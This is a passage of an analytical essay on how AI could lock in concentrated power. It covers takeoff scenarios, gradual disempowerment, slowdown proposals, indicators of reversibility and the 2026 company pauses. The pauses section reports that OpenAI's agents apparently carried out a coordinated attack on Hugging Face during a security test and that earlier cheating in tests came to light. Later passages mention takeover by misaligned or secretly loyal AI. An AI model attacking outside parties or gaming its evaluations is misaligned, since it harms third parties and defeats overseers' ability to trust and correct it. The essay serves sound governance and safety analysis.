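Early choices in the AI transition can limit later ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States would now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize the government. As it became clearer who stood to gain from a seizure of power, those people would have more reason to resist a rule against it and more power to block that rule. Machine-learning researchers could refuse to work for a reckless company, but they would lose most of that influence once AI did their jobs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that how people secure and monitor AI systems matters much more once those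 systems can build their successors. A training flaw that nobody noticed in month three could be in every later system by month thirteen.

Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. The usual limits on a lead could still prevent that, because the easy gains might run out, rivals might steal the model, and nuclear-armed states would still have their weapons.

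### A slower takeoff led by industry

Software might instead improve steadily, with growth depending on chips, power stations and robots. Better AI would earn more money, which would buy more hardware, which would in turn make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops like this to run more slowly than the one inside AI research, because they require physical construction.

Suppose automated factories start with 1 per cent as much output as the rest of the world economy and double their output every year, while the rest stays the same. After three years they produce 8 per cent as much as the rest, after five years 32 per cent, and in the seventh year they overtake it. Events might then run in this order:

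1. **Years 0 to 3.** Several countries have similar AI, and each needs the others' chips, machines or minerals. The main powers can bargain over a settlement.
2. **Years 3 to 7.** Robots become cheap enough for armies and police forces. Each government decides how many human soldiers and officers to keep, and who commands the machines.
3. **Years 7 to 15.** Industry becomes large enough to expand beyond Earth, and governments or companies divide up the first valuable sites.

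These dates come from the invented starting figures, and Binder's one-year doubling time assumes full automation. With a two-year doubling time, the automated factories would take about 13 years instead of seven to overtake the rest.

Here the settlement, the transfer of enforcement and the claims in space are separate junctures, so people could see how the first turned out before they reached the next. More people would have a say, since a factory needs land, electricity and permits. Opponents already use this leverage. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company that improved its software on the chips it already had would need no such permission. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect that an explosion involving the whole chain of chip production would spread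 power across many countries and industries.

An early choice could still determine a later one. If the settlement gave one country a majority of votes, that country would probably command any joint automated force. If governments automated their armies without outside inspection, a later treaty on space would depend on promises that nobody could check. Once enforcement was automated, citizens would have less power over the delegates who negotiated that treaty.

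An emergency could also reverse the order. If a war in year two led governments to rush robots into their armies and police forces, they would negotiate the settlement after they had stopped depending on their own soldiers, and would have less reason to protect anyone else's interests in it. The outcome would be much like that of the software-led scenario, even though growth was never especially fast.

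### Gradual change with no clear moment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described how people could lose influence without a coup, a takeover or a sudden lead, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, these institutions need people less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes people voluntarily handing over influence step by step, because each step makes sense to whoever takes it.

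The changes could plausibly begin with companies replacing staff with AI to keep up with competitors. Tax revenue from wages would then shrink, and governments would come to depend on the owners of AI. Officials would ask AI systems to draft policies that the officials no longer had time to understand. Elections would continue, but voters would choose between options that AI prepared and learn about them from AI-produced media.

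If institutions handed AI 5 per cent of the decisions still made by people each year, people would be making half of the original decisions after about 14 years and a tenth after 45. None of those years would be critical on Capoccia and Kelemen's test, because the same choice would come up again the next year. But returning decisions to people would become harder over time. A government that had trained no tax inspectors for 20 years, for example, could not go back to human ones simply by passing a law.

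The main objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment is that people would still own things and vote. If AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them to warn of lost influence and help prevent it. Pensioners do little paid work but are a powerful group of voters in most democracies. On this view, gradual disempowerment would happen only if AI failed to serve its users or users didn't care about losing influence.

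The pensioners are weak evidence because the younger people who run their governments and armies expect to grow old themselves. Governments funded by oil are a closer comparison, since they depend little on their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, though political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still is. This suggests institutions built before the money arrives can survive it, though Norway still needs Norwegians to run the state and defend it.

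Aligned AI advisers would help with part of the problem. A person could learn from one that her influence was shrinking and still be unable to stop it alone, because a company or country that refused to automate would fall behind those that automated. She would need an agreement among competitors, which is easier to reach while they still depend on voters and workers. The time for action on this path is therefore limited too, but no event marks when it ends.

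### Can anyone choose the speed?

The most ambitious recent proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios reports that the plan calls for a deal among all the major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would then move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, wants AI companies to disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders can check their work. He accepts that governments will probably not listen.

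The plan would move something like the software-led sequence closer to the industrial one. It would also create a new juncture, because the slowdown agreement would be a founding settlement whose rules could outlast the reason for them. Governments would have to sign it before any of them had a decisive lead, so the plan depends on their acting before they see an emergency.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for gaining much less time, an extra year or two. That is about as long as countries took to ratify the expansion of the UN Security Council, but less than the EU needed to pass its AI Act. It would probably be enough to agree on tests or inspections that were already drafted, but too little to develop them from scratch.

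The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. In the software-led example, the last five doublings take two months. A six-month pause just before them would give governments eight months instead of two, when they knew most about what they faced. But the leading company would have to stop just as its lead began to grow. Companies paused some of their own training in 2026, but a company that stops alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up.

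A pause can also make the later burst of progress faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If companies stopped improving their models for two years while chip production continued at that pace, they would resume with about 11 times as many chips. To avoid this, a slowdown has to limit chip production too, or let progress continue at a reduced rate.

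By similar reasoning, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier, so that researchers use up some of the easy software gains while chips are scarcer, making the fastest phase less extreme. They also suggest safety tests before release, which would need international agreement, and a strong lead for the United States and its allies, which would give them room to slow down at the most dangerous point. This lead reduces haste by increasing one side's advantage, so it helps only if the leader keeps its promise to share power afterwards. They admit that it would be very hard to make that promise credible.

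Critics of delay object that it also gives more time to people who want to entrench themselves. A slowdown would probably leave the most capable AI with a few licensed companies and the governments that supervise them. MacAskill's essay for Forethought does not discuss delay, but its idea of lock-in escape velocity implies that 14 extra years would help anyone already in office, particularly if they had AI good enough for surveillance.

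As an invented example, suppose that without delay there is a 40 per cent chance of a bad arrangement becoming permanent, and that 14 years of preparation would cut it to 25 per cent. Suppose also that in each year of the delay there is some chance that a group entrenches itself before the preparation takes effect. The delay is then worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1.6 per cent a year, so a small yearly risk can cancel a large benefit over a long delay. A two-year delay with the same benefit would be worthwhile at a yearly risk of up to about 10 per cent, but so large a benefit is unlikely in so short a time.

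The objection is strongest against a slowdown that relies on secrecy and a few licence-holders. Publishing the work, as Kokotajlo proposes, would make it harder for a supervised company to build up power unnoticed. A fixed end date would also make this harder, unless the members could renew the slowdown indefinitely.

Governments could also delay particular steps instead of AI as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, so that people can use better AI to think about how to divide the stars. A legislature could similarly require a minimum number of human soldiers and police officers until it had tested rules for commanding machines, while letting AI for checking treaty compliance or translating negotiations advance as fast as possible. These delays give up fewer of AI's benefits than a general slowdown, because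 they leave medicine and most of the economy alone. They would be hardest to maintain in a war against an enemy who was using robots without such limits.

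## What signs would show that arrangements are becoming harder to reverse?

Delaying a step, such as replacing soldiers or sending probes to other stars, helps only if people can tell when they are about to lose the chance to reverse it. No single unit measures reversibility, but four narrower questions about an arrangement can be answered: who could undo it, what they would have to give up, how long it would take, and how fast the sacrifice and the time required are growing.

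| Arrangement | Who could undo it | How long it would take | Is it getting harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord on AI | Any signatory, for itself | Days | Slowly, as auditors and standard-writers come to depend on it |
| Ban on national claims in space | Any party to the Outer Space Treaty, for itself | A year's notice | No, and leaving becomes more tempting as launches get cheaper |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, Parliament and a qualified majority of governments | Months for a delay, years for a rewrite | Yes, as companies pay to comply and regulators hire staff |
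| Veto in the UN Security Council | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members | Nobody has managed it in 81 years | Hardly, because it was almost impossible from the start |

The last column is the most useful for spotting a critical juncture. The veto is much harder to undo than the accord, but it will be about as hard to undo next year as it is now, so the chance to undo it isn't shrinking. An arrangement that is easy to undo today but getting harder to undo every month deserves more attention.

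Some decisions are also much easier to make than to undo. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's yearly report, counts 225 executive orders that President Trump signed in 2025. His orders on foreign aid in effect eliminated several agencies and institutes that Congress had created. A later president could revoke those orders with a signature, but would then have to hire new staff and rebuild the offices.

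### When undoing takes longer than entrenching

The warning sign is that people would need longer to undo an arrangement than someone else needs to entrench it. In the earlier example, a ruler needed 40 of a state's 100 security units to carry out an illegal order. Suppose the government replaces two human units with machines each month, and parliament needs nine months to pass a law stopping the programme.

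| Month in which parliament starts | Machine units then | Machine units when the law passes | Human refusals that would stop an illegal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 61 of 82 |
| 5 | 10 | 28 | 61 of 72 |
| 10 | 20 | 38 | 61 of 62 |
| 11 | 22 | 40 | No number is enough |

Parliament has to start before month 11, when only 22 units are machines and the programme still looks harmless. The deadline is

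40 / (units replaced per month) − (months needed to pass the law)

which here is 20 − 9 = 11. If the government replaced four units a month, the deadline would be 10 − 9 = 1. Doubling the pace costs parliament ten of its eleven months, because it still needs nine months to pass a law.

Even month 11 is optimistic, because with the values used earlier, commanders no longer refuse together once nine units are machines, which happens halfway through the fifth month. To prevent that, parliament would have to start more than four months before the first machine arrived.

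A full reversal also takes longer the later it starts. If the army can train only one human unit a month, each month of delay adds two months to the job. If the law passed with 38 machine units in service, replacing them all with people would take more than three years.

These numbers are invented, but a real parliament could estimate the pace of replacement from procurement contracts and how long a law takes from past legislation.

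### The leader's advantage

The simplest measure of a lead is the number of months before a rival matches the leader's best model. The 2025 estimate that China was about six months behind may already have been too high by the end of that year. IMD (2026), a Swiss business school that tracks AI risk, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-5 in December 2025, about four months after OpenAI released it. The gaps between American companies were even shorter. xAI claimed the top place on a popular leaderboard on 17 November 2025, and Google released a strong competitor the next day.

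A fixed lag matters more as progress speeds up, so a better measure is the lag divided by the time capability takes to double. A three-month lag is three-quarters of a doubling if capability doubles every four months, but three doublings if it doubles every month. It would be a danger sign if the gap passed one doubling and then widened for two model generations in a row.

Like the 2025 estimates, the measure leaves out systems that companies keep private. Rivals may also match a benchmark score by training on the leader's outputs, without being able to make the next advance themselves.

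### Concentration of computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of measured AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had 15 per cent. The data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and secret clusters are the most likely to be missing.

Measured concentration also depends on whether countries or companies count as the holders. Economists often add up the squares of the holders' shares, then divide one by that sum to get the number of equal holders that would be just as concentrated. Counting each country as one holder, with 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, gives 0.75² + 0.15², or about 0.59, which is equivalent to fewer than two holders. If five American companies each held 15 per cent and three Chinese companies each held 5 per cent, the sum would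 be 0.12, equivalent to about eight holders. The American government could therefore reduce the figure from about eight to fewer than two in a day by taking control of its companies, even if no chips moved.

Legal control over chips may be a better early sign than ownership. IMD reports that the White House blocked sales of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips to China and later approved up to 35,000 chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It would be dangerous if one decision-maker could direct more than half of the chips suitable for frontier training. That share could mislead, though, because better algorithms let a small holder do more, and a company may own chips that its customers have already reserved.

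### The share of AI research that AI leads

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the model does the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so bias in those models could affect the result.

Two readings cannot establish a trend. By February 2027, the share would be about 50 per cent if it kept rising by the same number of points, or more than 90 per cent if the odds kept multiplying by the same factor.

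The share of projects led by AI is also a poor measure of reversibility unless we know whether people could still take the work back. A company could test this by switching off its AI researchers for a month and recording how much work continued. It would be dangerous if human staff could no longer run the experiments or explain the previous month's results. Staff might keep these abilities even if AI led 90 per cent of routine projects, but lose them if it led only 30 per cent of all projects and those included every important one.

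Human researchers have influence while companies need them, and they can still use it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, writes in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories signed an open letter in late July 2026. According to Tang, the letter asked the US government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself.

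### How many people must agree before force is used

Governments do not publish the number of people who would have to cooperate in a crackdown, so an observer has to estimate it. About 200,000 troops took part in the 1989 crackdown in Beijing. If each operator or technician could do the work of ten soldiers, a similar crackdown would need 20,000 people. If each could do the work of 100, it would need 2,000, few enough for a ruler to choose personally for their loyalty. An estimate that low would be a sign of danger even if the rest of the army were still human.

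Counting machines is easier than counting the people needed to operate them, but less informative. According to IMD, Ukraine's drone production rose from 2.2 million in 2024 to 4.5 million in 2025, but these figures don't show how many people must still fly, arm and launch the drones.

The number of suppliers who could refuse also matters. IMD says the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and that xAI agreed to put its Grok model on classified networks without restrictions on its use. If the four systems were interchangeable, the Pentagon would need only one willing company, and Anthropic's refusal would change little.

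An estimate of this kind can stay the same while control changes completely. An army might still employ 2,000 operators after one office gains sole authority to update the software. It might also require a person to approve every decision but allow only 20 seconds for each. A useful audit would also cover who can change which instructions the machines follow, and whether anyone else has to agree.

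### Expiry clauses, and whether anyone uses them

Term limits set an end date for a ruler's power. El Salvador's constitution banned immediate re-election, but President Nayib Bukele's allies in Congress replaced Supreme Court judges in 2021, and he won a second term in 2024. Congress abolished presidential term limits in 2025. The text of the constitution did not change until four years after the judges were replaced, so anyone watching only the text would have missed the earlier sign.

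In 2025, by contrast, Fiji's Supreme Court upheld the 2013 constitution but, as Nord and colleagues report, significantly lowered the thresholds for amending it. A monitor that counted only losses of reversibility would miss this change.

The reversibility of an AI agreement should be judged by whether it has a review clause, whether it lapses if nobody acts, and whether past reviews took place on time. The record so far is poor. The UN has never held the review conference that its Charter anticipated for 1955, and the Pentagon's 2026 deadline for updating its policy on autonomous weapons passed with the old review process still in place. One missed review date may be ordinary delay, but two in a row would be a serious warning sign, especially if the people who benefit from the arrangement also set the agenda.

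Regular reviews can also mislead. A legislature can hold every required review of its emergency powers and still renew them each year without debate. Comparing the renewed text with the original, and counting how often a review changed anything, would show whether the reviews are a formality.

### What V-Dem's index catches, and when

V-Dem combines the judgements of more than 4,200 experts into a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. The index covers elections, the courts, the legislature and civil liberties. At the end of 2025, V-Dem found 44 countries becoming more autocratic, with 41 per cent of the world's population, a record.

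The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues write that a decline of this size took over four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about a decade under the leaders of India and Turkey. The part of the index that covers Congress's ability to check the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. The electoral part hardly changed because the experts reassess elections only when one takes place, so the 2025 election scores still reflect the 2024 vote. Any effect of the November 2026 midterms should first appear in the 2027 edition.

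Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. The V-Dem team concludes that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. That may be true, but the ratio of 15 out of 28 exaggerates the danger because it excludes recent recoveries. Countries leave the list when their decline ends, as South Korea and Mauritius did in 2025.

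Some countries recover from democratic decline faster than others. Mauritius was a democracy again a year after a 2024 election brought in a new government. Poland also changed its government after an election, in 2023, but at the end of 2025 it was still less democratic than in 2015, partly because some of the previous government's changes were hard to undo. A danger sign would be a country's democracy score falling further in one electoral term than comparable countries have ever recovered in one term.

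The index also identifies decline late. The 2025 data added ten countries to the list, a median of two and a half years after the first year of decline that V-Dem now records for each. The delay was one year for the United States and Kuwait and 12 for Croatia. It was nine for Cambodia, because each year's decline was too small to stand out.

Expert scores can also reflect a shared mood. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) found little sign of a worldwide decline in objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and suggested that coders might have become more pessimistic. Pessimism would not explain a fall as large as the American one, but the possibility is a good reason to check expert scores against counts of events. Within V-Dem's own margins of error, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

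Event counts are faster but can lack a historical baseline. The Trump Action Tracker, led by Christina Pagel of University College London, had logged 2,651 actions and statements that it considers authoritarian when V-Dem published its report. Without a similar count for earlier presidents, nobody can say how unusual that total is.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work, which is the best available test of whether anyone can still interrupt AI development. OpenAI's immediate reason was a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a security test. Tang adds that the later review disclosed earlier cheating in tests, which came to light only because an outside company had been harmed.

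| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at deploying its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The training, after the two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The run itself |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments, according to a post of 31 August | Neither, as far as the post shows |
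| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | From late September, with no fixed end | Nothing at first; OpenAI wanted more safeguards in place |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Associated Press reported the September pause. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised.

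Outsiders cannot easily estimate how much the pause hurt OpenAI. If capability doubles every four months, a company that stopped work for two weeks would fall about 8 per cent behind a rival that kept going. But OpenAI stopped only part of its work, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Investors did not seem alarmed. The day after the news about GPT-6.1, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

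Managers could therefore quickly stop an important training run for a few weeks, and their company could bear the consequences. Nobody outside the companies had to agree to the restart. The pauses also followed actual incidents, one of which had harmed another company, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop because of a warning alone.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. IMD describes the change as replacing the policy with a roadmap of nonbinding commitments, though the policy kept its name.

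Six months later Anthropic paused some training anyway, so the weaker pledge did not predict its short-run behavior. But the pause covered only part of its training and lasted several weeks, much less than the company had once promised. Under the new condition, the policy calls for a pause only once the company has a large lead, when it also has the most power to ignore its own rules. It no longer calls for one in a close race, when pausing would set the company back most.

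Tang asks whether voluntary pledges can be enough without international cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive promised on 12 September to keep outside evaluators permanently on site, and OpenAI soon followed. Such evaluators could help find problems sooner, but if they cannot stop a run or block a restart, those decisions will still belong to the companies. The things to record after any pause are therefore the time from incident to halt, the longest halt that a company accepts while a rival continues, and whether anyone outside the company has to approve the restart.

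### Why one clock measures little

IMD's *AI Safety Clock* is the best-known attempt to express AI risk as a single number. It started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and had reached 26 by that December, after a move that IMD (2024) attributed to advances in AI agents, open-source models and defence work. IMD (2025) announced a four-minute jump to 20 in September 2025, and the clock moved to 18 in March 2026. IMD sets the clock using expert judgement and a dashboard of more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds.

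The clock measures the risk that AI will act without human oversight and cause serious harm, not the risk of lock-in. If a dictator's AI obeyed him perfectly, it would be under human control, so the clock might not move closer to midnight even if his rule became permanent.

IMD said in March that the next move of its AI Safety Clock might depend on signs such as AI systems coordinating with one another. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, but in early September the clock still stood at 18 minutes to midnight. There may be good reasons for that, but outsiders can't check them because IMD has not published a rule for what a minute represents.

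Any combined score depends on an assumption about how lock-in would happen, and people disagree about that. Suppose a monitor rates six indicators from 1 to 10, and five are at 1 while one is at 10. The average is 2.5, which looks low. If any one of the six routes is enough to make an arrangement permanent, the right summary is the highest score, 10. If all six conditions have to hold at once, it is the lowest, 1.

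The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has run since 1947, shows how a single measure of many risks can mislead. In 2026 it stood at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, for reasons that included nuclear weapons, climate change, AI and the rise of autocracy. *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that the clock combines unlike risks and has followed the anxieties of elites at least as much as objective danger. In the 1960s, for example, it moved away from midnight despite nuclear near misses. The newsletter is openly enthusiastic about technology, but its objection to combining risks holds whatever one thinks of AI.

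Formation Research, a small nonprofit that studies lock-in, lists separate threat models, including a takeover by misaligned AI, lasting authoritarian rule that uses AI, a long-term concentration of economic power, and gradual disempowerment. For each, it names mechanisms, such as secretly loyal AI systems, and possible remedies, such as audits to find them. It has also proposed tests that would prompt language models and score their answers for signs of lock-in risk.

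Treating the routes to lock-in separately is the right starting point, and the list includes some that IMD's clock leaves out. But the list has no readings or thresholds, so it cannot show whether any route is becoming more likely. Tests of language models would also miss most of the problem. A perfectly well-behaved model could still run an army that answers to one person, and the danger would come from who gives the orders.

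### Early signs and false alarms

Most published indicators show that an arrangement has already hardened. The useful ones change while people can still act.

| What to watch | Early sign | Sign that comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage | The leader stops selling or describing its best systems | Rivals give up competing at the frontier |
| Computing power | One authority gains the legal power to direct other owners' chips | One holder owns most of the chips |
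| AI research | Staff cannot do a month's work with the AI switched off | Nobody can check what the AI is building |
| Use of force | One office gains sole control of software updates | Machines carry out an order that people refused |
| Expiry clauses | Allies of the ruler replace the judges who interpret the limit | The legislature abolishes the limit |
| Democracy | The legislature stops investigating the executive | An election can no longer change the government |

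Early signs are less reliable. Government censorship of the media worsened substantially in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025. Among the 44 countries that V-Dem lists as becoming more autocratic, it worsened in 32. If the two counts are comparable, at least 12 countries with more censorship, or just over a quarter, were not on the list. (The periods differ a little, so this is a rough figure.)

Rare dangers produce mostly false alarms, even with a good detector. Suppose an arrangement has a 2 per cent chance each year of starting to harden, an indicator catches 90 per cent of such cases, and it also goes off in 10 per cent of ordinary years. When it does go off, the chance that the danger is real is

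0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16 per cent

If two such indicators gave a warning together and their errors were independent, the figure would rise to about 62 per cent. But their errors would often be correlated. A burst of AI progress could raise both the leader's advantage and the share of research led by AI, and an enthusiastic press release could raise estimates of both.

A 16 per cent chance is still enough to justify a modest response. If acting would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever its burden is less than 16 per cent of that loss. A single alarm might therefore justify an inspection, or a rule that new machine units need a second signature. Stopping a national programme for years should require several signs from unrelated sources.

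Repeated alarms can lead people to ignore later ones. Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* reports that some critics think the Doomsday Clock's warnings could become the public policy version of the boy who cried wolf. A monitoring group can guard against this by publishing its thresholds in advance, attaching a response to each one, and keeping a public record of alarms that were not borne out.

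Past alarms need to be scored with care, because a successful response makes an alarm look false. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and parliament voted it down within hours. Anyone who scored alarms only by whether democracy broke down would count a warning about Yoon as a mistake, although the episode was a near miss. A fairer test would also count an alarm as correct if the old arrangement survived because people acted.

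People who wait for certainty will usually act too late. In Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the political scientist Carolina Plescia lists three ingredients: strong democratic institutions, action by society such as non-violent protest, and, most importantly, early action. In the example of the 100 units, parliament would have had to act by month 10, when 80 of the units were still human, on an alarm that was probably false.
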